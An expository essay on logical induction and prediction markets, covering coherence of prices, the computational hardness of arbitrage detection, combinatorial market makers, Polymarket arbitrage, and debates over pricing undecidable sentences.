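| none | $99 to $108.90 | $0 |

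Svozil's theorem limits traders by showing that each one fails in some market, which may differ from trader to trader. A logical inductor is a market, and its existence requires a single series of prices that resists every efficient trader. The theorem therefore doesn't limit logical inductors, which Svozil doesn't discuss.

Prices that defeat one trader can be exploited by another. Svozil points out that a second trader could run the program that generates the prices and bet on each move in advance. If it staked everything each time, it would double its wealth every day without ever risking more than it started with. If the first trader is efficient, the second can be too. This is why the logical induction algorithm needs TradingFirm. Defeating a trader is also easier in Svozil's market, because prices there can move in any direction, whereas shares in a sentence have to be valued in plausible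 worlds.

The second trader is more relevant to logical induction than the theorem is. Svozil shows that if a computable series of prices changes every day, some computable trader profits from it every day. A logical inductor's prices are also computable, and a trader with enough time to calculate them can exploit the market with sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". A computable market can therefore resist all efficient traders but not all computable ones, so the definition must limit the traders' computing time.

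Svozil also proves that no program can determine from a trader's code whether the trader will ever make a profit, even if the price rises by $1 every day. The trader could wait until some other program stops and then buy, so predicting its profit would require predicting whether that program stops. The same method shows that no program can identify logical inductors from their code. If a logical inductor is changed to set every price to zero forever once some other program stops, it remains a logical inductor only if that program never stops. Watching the prices doesn't settle the question either, because any finite number of days is compatible with both answers. Knowing requires a proof about the particular program, such as the one Garrabrant and colleagues give for theirs.

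### Is a reasoner rational if efficient traders can't exploit it?

Critics of Dutch book arguments often object that belief isn't the same as willingness to bet. A person who never gambles still has beliefs, and can hold them for good or bad reasons. Applied to logical induction, the objection is that meeting the criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational.

The first part is clearly correct if it is about what someone believes at a particular time. The reasoner who is 99% sure of an uncomputed digit can meet the criterion, and so can the one who is certain on day 23 that 1+1 isn't 2. The criterion also applies only to prices, not the reasons behind them, so a lucky guess built into a program counts as much as a careful inference.

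No reasoner that runs in polynomial time can be a logical inductor over a theory that can describe the reasoner's program. A person produces only a finite list of opinions in a lifetime, and a finite list neither meets nor violates the logical induction criterion.

Dogramaci makes a related objection to the argument that defends standard probability theory by scoring beliefs on their distance from the truth. He argues that a rational attitude is different from an accurate one, even a provably accurate one, so the argument doesn't support the demand for logical omniscience. His distinction is just as much of a problem for a betting criterion, because a price can lose no money without the reasoner having good grounds for it.

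Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires logical omniscience, and that our ordinary judgments about who is rational are consistent with this and even support it. If he is right, a logical inductor is irrational on every day that it doubts a theorem, and a criterion that limits the traders only describes an acceptable way to fall short of rationality. The criterion would still have some value, since a logical inductor's prices approach $1 for every theorem.

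Other proposals judge a limited reasoner at a particular time, which logical induction doesn't do. Pettigrew uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information to explain when it is fair to criticise someone for not knowing some logic. Suppose there is a $1 prize for naming a remote digit of π. A guess is worth about 10 cents, so it makes sense to compute the digit if the computation costs less than 90 cents. Someone who could compute it for a cent but doesn't is at fault, while someone who would have to spend $5 isn't. The logical induction criterion doesn't support this kind of judgment because it doesn't account for the resources used in thinking.

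Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice. They require coherence only locally. This suits cases where people can use a fact for one purpose but not another. For example, someone may remember a phone number when dialling it but be unable to say whether it contains two 7s. Elga and Rayo assess particular decisions by everyday standards, whereas the logical induction criterion applies to an endless series of prices.

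Garrabrant and colleagues have a defence that doesn't depend on the idea that losing money is irrational. They designed their algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties on their list, being computable and being unexploitable by efficient traders. Versions of ten others turned out to follow from these two. People had proposed many of the ten for separate reasons, long before anyone combined them with a market.

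| Property | Early source |
|---|---|
| Trust in one's own future reasoning | David Hilbert, 1902 |
| Knowledge of one's own beliefs | Jaakko Hintikka, 1962 |
| No certainty without proof | Rudolf Carnap, 1962 |
| Coherence in the limit | Haim Gaifman, 1964 |
| Prediction as good as any computable method's | Ray Solomonoff, 1964 |
| Correct frequencies for unpredictable facts | Leonard Savage, 1967 |

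A single condition that implies so many properties people already wanted probably has something to do with good reasoning, whatever we think of bets. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the case for standard probability theory, which also gets some of its support from the good properties that follow from avoiding Dutch books. They claim only that their criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logic, and accept that people can disagree about how well it achieves some of the properties.

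This is a good answer to the complaint that the criterion is only about money, but it doesn't answer the complaint about particular days. Garrabrant and colleagues often prove weaker versions of the properties than were originally proposed. "No certainty without proof", for example, holds only in the limit. The other properties have the same weakness, so even all ten together allow a price of 99 cents for a claim about a single unknown digit.

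## Do prices of compound statements agree with prices of their parts?

In any coherent set of prices, the price of "A or B" equals the price of A plus the price of B, minus the price of "A and B". A logical inductor's prices satisfy this equation in the limit. On a particular day, they come close to satisfying it for relations that an efficient program can list, but they can violate it badly for other relations.

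### Coherence in the limit

Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices come from a single probability distribution over the consistent worlds if they meet three conditions for all sentences A and B:

- If the theory proves A, then A costs $1.
- If the theory disproves A, then A costs nothing.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then "A or B" costs as much as A and B together.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader for each way the limiting prices could be inconsistent. Suppose A and B exclude each other and their prices approach 30 and 40 cents, but the price of "A or B" approaches 60 cents instead of 70. From some day onwards, all three prices stay very close to their limits, and the deductive process has released enough sentences to rule out every world where A and B are both true. The trader then buys one share of "A or B" and sells one share each of A and B every day.

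| World | Worth of the share bought | Owed on the shares sold |
|---|---|---|
| Only A true | $1 | $1 |
| Only B true | $1 | $1 |
| Neither true | nothing | nothing |

The shares' payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the price difference of about 10 cents a day. It never loses money and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. If "A or B" were too expensive, a trader could profit from the opposite trades. For the other two conditions, if a theorem's limiting price is below $1, a trader buys it every day, and if a disprovable sentence's limiting price is above zero, a trader sells it every day.

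The trader doesn't have to compute when to start, because the starting day can be written into its program. For some whole number s, the trader that starts on day s succeeds. That trader is efficient, so the criterion, which covers every efficient trader, applies to it.

The argument doesn't require anyone to find out whether A or B is true, so it also applies to undecidable sentences. A market that only records proofs fails this test. If φ is undecidable, that market prices both φ and not-φ at $0 forever, but eventually prices "φ or not-φ" at $1. Every day, a trader can get a share of φ and a share of not-φ for free, and the pair is worth $1 in every plausible world.

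Like logical induction, an earlier algorithm that Demski published in 2012 is computable and has coherent limits, according to Garrabrant and colleagues.

### Relations that prices follow before the proofs arrive

Provability induction makes a logical inductor confident that the slow program described earlier outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but it doesn't cover the separate prices of "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2". By another theorem, the sum of these three prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows. This theorem holds for any fixed number of efficiently listed sequences of sentences, as long as the theory proves for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true.

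Suppose the three prices are 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.20. When the deductive process finishes running the program, exactly one of the sentences turns out to be true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. Before then, all three sentences may be true in some plausible worlds, where the trader would lose $1.80. The trader therefore sells one set of shares and waits for the process to settle the three sentences before selling another. If the total were 20 cents too high infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market.

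The trader corrects only the total, so it doesn't need to predict the program's output. Other traders can move the individual prices as they find evidence about it.

The most general theorem of this kind covers any linear relation between sentences. Let A<sub>n</sub> be a combination of shares and cash, such as "one share of each of these three sentences, minus $1". An efficient program must be able to write A<sub>n</sub> down, possibly with amounts that vary continuously with the prices, and the total amount of shares and cash must stay below some fixed limit. Then

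lim inf (lowest value of A<sub>n</sub> in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P<sub>∞</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) ≤ lim inf P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>).

Here P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) is the cost of the combination at day n's prices, and P<sub>∞</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) is its cost at the limiting prices. For example, if the combination is worth at least $2 in every consistent world, its cost can't fall well below $2 on infinitely many days. A matching inequality limits the cost from above.

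Garrabrant and colleagues describe seven sequences of sentences. For each n, exactly three of the seven sentences in position n are true, but it is hard to tell which three. When n is large, the prices of those seven sentences on day n add up to about $3. The theorem also covers implications. Suppose a second program outputs 0 whenever a first program outputs an error message. In the long run, the price of "the second program outputs 0" can't be much lower than the price of "the first program outputs an error message".

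### Incoherence elsewhere on the same day

These theorems apply to the prices of the nth sentences on day n. They don't limit the prices on day 10 for what the program does on input one million, so each of the three outputs could have a price of $1.

The published algorithm's prices are incoherent every day. Only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day, but there are infinitely many sentences of the form "φ or not-φ". All but finitely many of these obvious truths therefore have a price of zero, and a trader that named one could get a million shares for free. Provability induction implies that no efficient trader can keep doing this. The underpriced sentences are always ones that no efficient trader checks systematically.

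### An error that no pair of sentences reveals

A reasoner might hope to find incoherence by checking a few related sentences at a time. Suppose A, B and C cost 50 cents each, and these three compounds cost $1 each:

- exactly one of A and B is true
- exactly one of B and C is true
- exactly one of A and C is true.

The prices for A, B and the first compound are coherent because they match a distribution that gives probability one half to "A is true and B is false" and one half to "A is false and B is true". The same is true of the other two pairs and their compounds. The prices for A, B, C and any two of the compounds are also coherent. For the first two compounds, a matching distribution gives probability one half to the world where only B is true and one half to the world where only B is false.

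All six prices together are incoherent, because there are only two truth values to share among three sentences.

| How many of A, B and C are true | How many compounds are true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |

A trader who sells one share of each compound collects $3 and owes at most $2, gaining at least $1 without having to trade A, B or C. If the three compounds have equal prices, the highest coherent price is about 67 cents each.

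The error can also span many more sentences. Suppose a market arranges 101 sentences in a ring, prices each at 50 cents, and prices "exactly one of these two is true" at $1 for each pair of neighbours. At most 100 of the 101 compounds can be true, because true and false can't alternate all the way around a ring with an odd number of places. A trader who sells all the compounds collects $101 and owes at most $100. If we leave out any one compound, the remaining prices are coherent.

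A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake on rings that an efficient program can list. The compounds use only "and", "or" and "not", so from the first day every plausible world gives them the truth values their parts require, and a trader who recognises the ring can bet against the mistake without risk. Errors that don't follow such a simple pattern are harder to recognise.

### Arbitrage and inequalities in probability

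Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, proves an exact link between sure profits and the laws of probability. The proof is in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Doty considers a set of trades, each of one share, and shows that the following are equivalent:

1. The trades make a profit in every possible world.
2. For every probability distribution, the expected value of the shares bought plus the cash received is greater than the expected value of the shares sold plus the cash paid.

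In Doty's example, a trader can buy A for 40 cents and B for 50 cents, and can sell "A and B" for 30 cents and "A or B" for 70 cents. The trader pays 90 cents and collects $1. If A and B are both true, the trader receives $2 and owes $2. If only one is true, the trader receives $1 and owes $1 on "A or B", and if neither is true, nobody owes anything. The trader keeps 10 cents in every case. The trade works because every probability distribution satisfies

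Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A or B),

while the market's prices don't.

The corresponding law for the three compounds is that their probabilities never add up to more than 2. A trader can thus make a sure profit exactly when the prices break a law of probability of this kind.

Doty also shows that finding the smallest possible profit is the same as solving MaxSAT, the problem of finding how many sentences in a list can be true at once. A trader who only sells shares makes the least profit when as many of the sentences as possible are true. At most two of the three compounds can be true, so a trader who collects $3 keeps at least $1. Buying a share counts as selling a share in the opposite sentence, with an adjustment to the cash. In the example with A and B, the list is not-A, not-B, "A and B" and "A or B". Exactly two of these are true in every world, so the trader always pays out $2.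 The trader has collected $2.10 after the adjustment, which leaves the same 10 cents.

### How hard it is to find incoherence

Checking coherence is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If every sentence in a list built with "and", "or" and "not" is priced at $1, the prices are coherent exactly when some world makes all the sentences true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, which also slows down Budgeter. Satisfiability is NP-hard, and any general method for checking coherence would solve it.

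If prices for k sentences are coherent, they are a weighted average of the share values in at most k + 1 worlds, and anyone given those worlds and weights can check the arithmetic. If prices are incoherent, some trade makes a sure profit, but confirming that the profit is sure can mean checking every world, and 60 basic sentences give more than a billion billion worlds. One world where the trade loses is enough to refute the claim of a sure profit, whereas in satisfiability one world is enough to prove that a formula can be true. Doty describes questions like the one about sure profit as coNP-hard.

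A reasoner that had to be coherent every day, even just about "and", "or" and "not", would have to solve these problems before setting its prices. Logical induction uses a weaker standard, which only requires the reasoner to remove the errors that efficient traders keep finding.

### Markets that are coherent by design

Some real prediction markets avoid incoherence by computing every price from one distribution. They use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at its current prices. A widely used one is the logarithmic market scoring rule, designed by the economist Robin Hanson. It gives each world ω the weight e<sup>q(ω)/b</sup>, where q(ω) is the number of shares sold so far that would pay out in ω, and b is a constant that controls how quickly prices move. The price of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, divided by the total weight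 of all worlds.

With two events A and B and no trades yet, each of the four worlds has weight 1, so A costs 50 cents and "A or B" costs 75 cents. If b is 100 and a trader buys about 110 shares of "A or B", the weight of each of the three worlds where that sentence is true triples. The weights are now 3, 3, 3 and 1, so the price of "A or B" rises to 90 cents and the price of A rises to 60 cents, although nobody has traded A. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) contrasts this with a racetrack, which handles different types of bet separately, so a bet on a horse to win doesn't directly change the odds that the horse will finish in the top two.

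If the market starts with no shares sold, the market maker can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of worlds. For 50 events and b = 100, this limit is about $3,500. The computation grows much faster than the limit as events are added, since 50 events give about 10<sup>15</sup> worlds.

Chen and colleagues proved that computing the exact prices is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. A fast method that works in general is therefore unlikely to exist. The problem remains #P-hard even if traders can bet only on sentences of the form "X or Y", or only on sentences of the form "X and Y", where X and Y are events or their negations.

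The proof uses prices to count the worlds where k sentences of the form "X or Y" about N events are all true. For each sentence, traders buy enough shares to multiply the weight of every world where it is true by 2<sup>N</sup>. A world where all k sentences are true ends up with weight 2<sup>kN</sup>. If there is at least one such world, the other worlds together weigh less than 2<sup>kN</sup>, so the number of worlds where all k are true is the total weight divided by 2<sup>kN</sup>, rounded down.

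For example, take the two sentences "A or B" and "not-A or B". Here N is 2, so each purchase multiplies weights by 4. After both purchases, the two worlds where B is true have weight 16, and the other two have weight 4. The total is 40, and 40/16 rounds down to 2, the number of worlds where both sentences are true. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the total weight from the market's prices as the purchases are made. Anyone who could compute the prices quickly could therefore also count these worlds quickly, and this counting problem is #P-hard.

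A fast method exists for deciding whether *any* world makes a list of such two-part sentences true, so exact pricing can be hard even where that question is easy. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that pricing is also #P-hard for a wider family of market makers than those using Hanson's rule, subject to some conditions on the function that sets their prices.

A market maker can still compute coherent prices quickly if it doesn't have to match Hanson's prices exactly. For bets on the position in which each horse finishes, Chen and colleagues propose a table with a row for each horse and a column for each position. After each trade, the program rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to about 1. A race with 20 horses needs only 400 numbers, even though the horses can finish in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Any table whose rows and columns add up to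 exactly 1 matches some distribution over those orders, so its prices are coherent. The table doesn't price bets such as "horse A beats horse B".

### Removing arbitrage bit by bit

Another approach is to let prices become incoherent and then repair them. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) tested this approach on bets about the 2010 US college basketball tournament, which had 63 games and 2<sup>63</sup> possible outcomes. The data included about 88,000 trades in 5,000 kinds of share.

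Their market maker runs many small markets separately, such as one for the number of games Duke wins and another for the number Cornell wins. Prices within each market are coherent, but prices in different markets can conflict. Duke and Cornell can't both win five or more games, because they would play each other in the fifth round if both got that far. Suppose "Duke wins at least five" costs 60 cents and "Cornell wins at least five" costs 55 cents. A trader could sell both for $1.15 and owe at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 15 cents.

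The market maker looks for such errors and corrects them by making the profitable trade itself. The quicker of its two methods for doing this is a form of constraint generation that builds on 2012 work by Dudík and colleagues. The market maker checks prices against a list of linear inequalities, such as "these two prices add up to at most $1", and trades whenever it finds that they violate one.

Checking inequalities is fast but can miss errors. For "exactly one of A and B", a natural list of inequalities requires the price to be at most the sum of the prices of A and B, at most $2 minus that sum, and at least the difference between the two prices. The prices in the three-sentence example meet all these conditions, because each compound's upper limit is exactly $1. The inequalities miss the error because they allow every share to be worth 50 cents, whereas in any real outcome a share is worth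 either $1 or nothing.

The slower method uses integer programming, which searches for the best solution in which certain quantities must be whole numbers. Here, each share must be worth 0 or 1. The program builds up coherent prices as a weighted average of possible outcomes:

1. It finds the best prices it can make from the outcomes it has so far.
2. It asks an integer programming solver for the outcome that would improve them most.
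3. It adds that outcome and repeats, until the remaining improvement is small enough.

The best coherent prices are the ones closest to the current prices, by a measure of distance that depends on the market maker's pricing rule. Kroer and colleagues show that this distance equals the largest profit a trader could guarantee. Moving to those prices gives that profit to the market maker. If a new trade interrupts the program's search for these prices, the program either leaves the current prices alone or makes a smaller correction that can't lose the market maker money.

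Integer programming is also NP-hard, so the solver can take too long. Kroer and colleagues expected typical cases to be easier than the worst ones, and their results partly support this. Early in the tournament, the full search was too slow. Once enough games had finished, it ran quickly and produced more accurate prices than the inequalities alone. Even before then, the solver could quickly determine which shares the finished games had already decided, and setting their prices accordingly improved accuracy.

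Kroer and colleagues want the market maker to keep prices coherent so that traders profit from information and not from computation. In logical induction, the traders supply the computation instead, and MarketMaker doesn't check whether prices are coherent.

### Arbitrage on a real exchange

People on real exchanges find and exploit incoherent prices. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studied Polymarket, an online exchange where people trade shares in future events. The paper estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage on questions settled between April 2024 and April 2025.

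| Source of the profit | Example | Approximate profit |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" shares in one statement | the pair costs less than $1 | $10.6 million |
| Several possible answers to one question | the "yes" prices of all candidates don't add up to $1 | $29 million |
| Two linked questions | who wins a state, and by what margin | $95,000 |

For about 41% of the 17,218 statements, the "yes" and "no" prices allowed a worthwhile profit at least once. In one extreme case, a trader bought both for less than 2 cents each and made almost $59,000. These trades carried some risk because the exchange doesn't carry out a set of orders all at once, so a trader might complete one purchase and miss the other.

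Suppose that in markets on linked questions, a share in "the Democrat wins the state" costs 48 cents, and shares covering every possible Republican winning margin cost 45 cents in total. Exactly one of these shares will pay out, so a trader can buy them all for 93 cents and collect $1.

The small profit from linked questions doesn't show that their prices were more coherent, because the links were hard to find, even for Saguillo and colleagues. They examined all 46,360 pairs of questions about the US election of November 2024, using a language model to list which combinations of answers were possible. The model flagged 1,576 pairs as linked. A program narrowed these to 374, and a check by hand confirmed only 13. The opportunities in those 13 pairs mostly came when there was little trading and less money to be made.

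They also counted only pairs of questions in which a group of answers to one must contain the true answer exactly when a group of answers to the other does. This leaves out one-way implications, such as that a team that wins a final must have won its semifinal. It also leaves out errors that appear only when three or more questions are compared together, so the check would have missed prices like those in the three-sentence example.

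## What should a share in an undecidable sentence cost?

No proof ever settles an undecidable sentence, so shares in it and in its negation never pay out. A logical inductor still makes the two prices add up to $1 in the limit, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world. Critics dispute whether the total should be $1, and whether logical induction gives any reason to think so.

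The logician J. Barkley Rosser found a good example of an undecidable sentence in the 1930s. *Incompleteness is beyond the logic of provability*, by the forum writer transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), describes it using a program that goes through every proof in Peano arithmetic, one by one. The program returns False if it finds a proof of R and True if it finds a refutation of R, where R is the sentence "this program returns True".

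If arithmetic is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute R. If it proved R, the program would find the proof and return False, and that run could be turned into a refutation of R. A refutation would likewise lead the program to return True, which would give a proof of R. Gödel's more famous sentence is a less convenient example because consistency alone doesn't rule out a refutation of it.

The program therefore runs forever and never returns True, so R is false, although arithmetic can't prove that. For someone who is sure that arithmetic is consistent, the right price depends on what makes a share pay out.

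| What sets the price | R | not-R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the sentence is true | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Whether a proof of it exists | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, in the limit | between $0 and $1 | the rest of the dollar | $1 |

### Classical logic in the trading rules

Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, which says that "A or not-A" is true for every sentence A. Abram Demski objects that logical induction assumes this law from the start. The published version enforces it through the plausible worlds. An earlier draft instead had a rule that let traders exchange equal numbers of shares in A and not-A for cash. If A costs 50 cents and not-A costs 45 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange the pair for $1. Traders keep buying and exchanging these pairs until the prices add up to $1. Similar rules can cover "and"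 and "or".

Demski concludes that logical induction provides no evidence for classical logic or classical probability, because its designers built both into its rules. He is right about undecidable sentences. The objection matters less for the theorems on calibration and frequencies, which assume that the theory proves or disproves every sentence in the list. Once A is proved, A is worth $1 and not-A is worth nothing, whether or not the rules include the law of excluded middle.

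The best-known alternative is intuitionistic logic, in which proving "A or B" requires proving A or proving B. It doesn't include the law of excluded middle, "A or not-A", since there may be no proof of either one. Demski reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version of logical induction based on this logic. In his version, the prices of a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to $1, but they do if we condition on the law of excluded middle. For example, suppose A costs 30 cents, not-A costs 20 cents and "A or not-A" costs 50 cents. Given "A or not-A", the probabilities of A and not-A are 30/50 and 20/50, or 60% and 40%.

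### Starting from goods instead of sentences

Eisenstat's version still begins with a choice of logic. Demski would rather start with a market that has no logic and see which logic best describes its trades. The goods in this market can be anything with a price between $0 and $1. Traders can sell a good short if they keep enough cash to buy it back at $1.

Some exchanges are safe whatever the prices are. A certificate that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is always worth at least as much as one that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow after a cloudy morning, so anyone holding the second should be willing to swap it for the first. Demski treats such safe exchanges as the market's version of implication. Cash corresponds to "true", since no good is ever worth more than $1.

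Selling short works as "not". In Demski's example, Alice wants to spend 70 cents on a good G, and Bob wants to use 30 cents to bet against it. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents. Alice buys one share. Bob sells one short and receives 70 cents, which gives him the $1 he needs to keep in reserve. If G falls to 50 cents, Bob can buy the share back and make 20 cents. His position is always worth $1 minus the price of G. Demski compares this with the rule for "not" in Łukasiewicz logic, where sentences can have truth values between 0 and 1.

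The prices of G and its negation therefore add up to $1 again, although nobody has assumed that G is true or false. The total comes from the cash that short sellers keep in reserve. But the law of excluded middle doesn't follow. In *Market Logic II*, the next post in Demski's series, "or" corresponds to the larger of two values, because someone who can choose freely between two goods can take the more valuable one. If G stays at 70 cents forever, the choice between G and its negation is worth only 70 cents. If G will eventually go to zero or $1, the holder can wait and take whichever share is worth $1, so the choice is worth $1.

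Demski sketches this market and leaves parts of it undefined, so it doesn't yet show which logic a neutral market would produce. But the prices of a sentence and its negation can add up to $1 in this market even when "A or not-A" costs less than $1, whereas with classical worlds both amounts would be $1.

### Splitting shares

Another forum writer, DaemonicSigil, turns the law of probability from Doty's example into a trading rule. In *Logical Share Splitting*, traders can exchange one share of A and one share of B for one share of "A and B" and one share of "A or B", or do the reverse. The two pairs are worth the same whether A, B, both or neither is true.

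The rule ties the four prices together. If A costs 60 cents, B costs 50 cents and "A or B" costs 80 cents, then "A and B" must cost 30 cents. If it cost 20 cents, a trader could buy shares in the two compound sentences for $1, exchange them for shares in A and B, and sell those for $1.10.

DaemonicSigil wants to use the rule in a market that pays for mathematical proofs, so that people can profit from proving different parts of a theorem. Suppose Alice can prove A, Bob can prove that A implies B, and shares of B cost 80 cents.

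1. Bob buys a share of B and exchanges it for a share of "B and A" and a share of "B and not-A".
2. Bob's proof shows that "B and A" is equivalent to A, so he exchanges that share for a share of A.
3. Alice buys the share of A from Bob for 90 cents, proves A and collects $1.

Each of them makes 10 cents, and neither had to know what the other could prove. A commenter asked why Bob doesn't just exchange B for A, since A implies B and the exchange can't cost the market anything. DaemonicSigil replied that the longer route also leaves Bob with a share of "B and not-A", which is useless here but could be a worthwhile hedge for a trader who isn't sure that A is provable.

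### Markets that pay only for proofs

*Should prices sum to $1 for undecidable sentences?* (DaemonicSigil, 2026) describes a market whose shares are tickets that anyone can redeem for $1 by proving the sentence written on them. A ticket's price is therefore the traders' estimate of the chance that someone will find a proof, which can be much lower than the chance that the sentence is true.

If the theory is consistent, at most one of A and not-A has a proof, so the two tickets should cost at most $1 together. They can cost less, because there may be no proof of either. In the discussion under *Logical Share Splitting*, DaemonicSigil argues that if traders know a sentence is undecidable, both tickets should cost nothing. The difference between $1 and the combined price is the traders' probability that nobody will ever settle the question. If A costs 30 cents and not-A costs 20 cents, that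 probability is 50%.

The forum post *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* explains why the usual Dutch book argument can't force the total up to $1. Suppose A and B exclude each other and cost 30 and 40 cents, while "A or B" costs 90 cents. A bookie could sell a bet on "A or B", buy bets on A and B, and keep the 20-cent difference. But if someone proves "A or B" without proving either part, the bookie owes $1 and collects nothing. Selling bets on A and B and buying one on "A or B" is safe, because a proof of either part is also a proof of "A or B". The argument therefore shows only that the prices of A and B can't add up to more than the price of "A or B".

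This conflicts with share splitting, which requires the two sides to be equal. Suppose a trader holds one ticket for R and one for not-R, neither of which ever pays. The splitting rule would let the trader exchange them for one ticket for "R and not-R" and one for "R or not-R". "R or not-R" is provable in classical logic, so the trader would gain $1. In intuitionistic logic it is provable only if one of R and not-R is provable, so both pairs of tickets are worthless. DaemonicSigil checks the other combinations of provable, refutable and undecidable sentences and finds that the rule never changes the total payout.

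Even then, the exact form of the rule matters. In classical logic, traders could also exchange a ticket for not-A and a ticket for B for tickets for "not-A and B" and "A implies B". If A and B are both R, this turns two worthless tickets into a ticket for "R implies R", which is provable.

DaemonicSigil's practical reason for giving up the law of excluded middle is that the law would stop bounties from working. Suppose a sponsor wants A proved or refuted and sells pairs of tickets, one in A and one in not-A, for 90 cents a pair. Under classical rules, anyone can exchange a pair for "A or not-A" and collect $1 without doing any mathematics. If the sponsor charges $1 instead, someone who settles A gains nothing from the pair. Under intuitionistic rules, only someone who proves or refutes A can collect on a 90-cent pair.

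A commenter objected that prices adding up to $1 are a good thing, because each price can then be read as the probability that the sentence is true. DaemonicSigil accepted that the problem for bounties is minor. If A costs 50 cents in a classical market, a prover can still profit by buying A before revealing the proof. But the prover would earn little from a sentence that everyone believes and nobody has proved, since its price is already close to $1.

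### Betting on a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market whose prices don't depend on proofs in a particular theory. They object that logical induction takes a theory such as Peano arithmetic for granted, and would prefer a market where people trust a theory because traders who use it make money. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a forum version of the paper, objects that logical induction in effect always exchanges a sentence and its negation together for $1, even if the theory can't settle the sentence.

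They also say that logical induction doesn't relate a general statement to its cases, which is too strong. Arithmetic proves that if 7 has some property then some number has it, so in the limit the general claim costs at least as much as the claim about 7. But the general claim can cost more than its cases justify. Arithmetic refutes "Rosser's program returns True within n steps" for every n, so the price of each of these sentences goes to zero, but the price of R, which says that the program returns True after some number of steps, doesn't go to zero.

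Some sentences are easy to bet on without a theory. A share in "there is an x such that…" can pay $1 when someone finds the x. A share in "for every x…" can pay $1 immediately, provided the holder returns the dollar if someone finds a counterexample. Neither method works for "for every position x in π, there is a later position y where the digit is a 7". Computing digits of π can't prove or refute this sentence, because after any number of digits, the 7s could either keep appearing forever or stop.

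Checking the sentence on larger and larger finite ranges of numbers doesn't work either. The sentence "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" is false, but it holds in every finite range because each has a largest number, such as 1,000 in the range from 1 to 1,000. A market that paid out on finite ranges would therefore always value the share at $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule for valuing shares approaches the right answer for every sentence of arithmetic.

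They turn each sentence into a game instead, adapting an idea from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The Verifier bets that the sentence is true, and the Falsifier bets that it is false. The Verifier chooses any finite set of numbers for each "there is", and the Falsifier does the same for each "for every". Once the players have made all their choices, a finite calculation determines the winner.

Suppose the Verifier pays 60 cents and the Falsifier pays 40 cents to play the game for the sentence about 7s.

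1. The Falsifier chooses positions 10 and 30. The Verifier now has to find a 7 after each of them.
2. The Verifier chooses position 39, which comes after both.
3. A program computes the 39th digit of π after the decimal point. It is a 7, so the Verifier collects the $1.

The two prices add up to $1 because the players together put up the dollar that one of them wins. In financial terms, a share in a "there is" sentence is an option. Its holder can exchange it for a share in any finite list of cases, which pays if at least one case is true. A share in a "for every" sentence is an obligation to accept a finite list that the opponent chooses, and it pays only if every case on the list is true.

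If π contains infinitely many 7s, the Verifier can always win by searching forward from the last position the Falsifier named. If the 7s stop somewhere, the Falsifier can win by naming a position after the last 7. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence constructively true if some program for the Verifier beats every program for the Falsifier. Their main result is that the price of every constructively true sentence approaches $1, since otherwise a trader could keep buying shares and winning games. The price approaches $0 if a program for the Falsifier always wins. They leave open what happens to the price when neither player has such a program.

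The theorem can't be correct as stated. A sentence of the form "this program stops on every input" means that for every input x there is a number of steps y after which the program has stopped. For each such sentence, one of the players has a winning program, for the same reason as in the game about 7s, so the theorem implies that the price approaches $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false. Someone could then guess "true" on each day that the price is above 50 cents and "false" on every other day, and for every program the guesses would eventually become correct and stay correct. But no computable method of guessing can do this, by a standard result in computability theory.

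The trouble comes from a rule that lets players pass so that they have time to work out their moves. Suppose a program never stops on input 12, and the Falsifier names 12. The Verifier has no winning reply but can keep the Falsifier from ever getting paid by passing every day.

A deadline for moves would fix this, but it would change what the prices mean. In the game about 7s, the Falsifier could name position 10<sup>100</sup>, and no known method would let the Verifier find a later 7 in time. The price would then depend on whether players can find a suitable y, and a share in a true sentence could be cheap because its game is hard to play. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note a similar problem in real markets, where it may cost more to play one side than the other. They suggest selling the playing strategies separately, so that people can allow for this cost when they read the price as a probability.

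### What classical worlds add

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "share" for different contracts. A classical market can also offer shares that pay out if a sentence has a proof. One commenter under *Logical Share Splitting* suggests trading "A has a proof" and "not-A has a proof" as separate sentences. Logic doesn't guarantee that either sentence is true, so traders can't exchange the pair for $1. DaemonicSigil thought this would be complicated to build into a real exchange, but a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic already prices such sentences, since they are statements about numbers.

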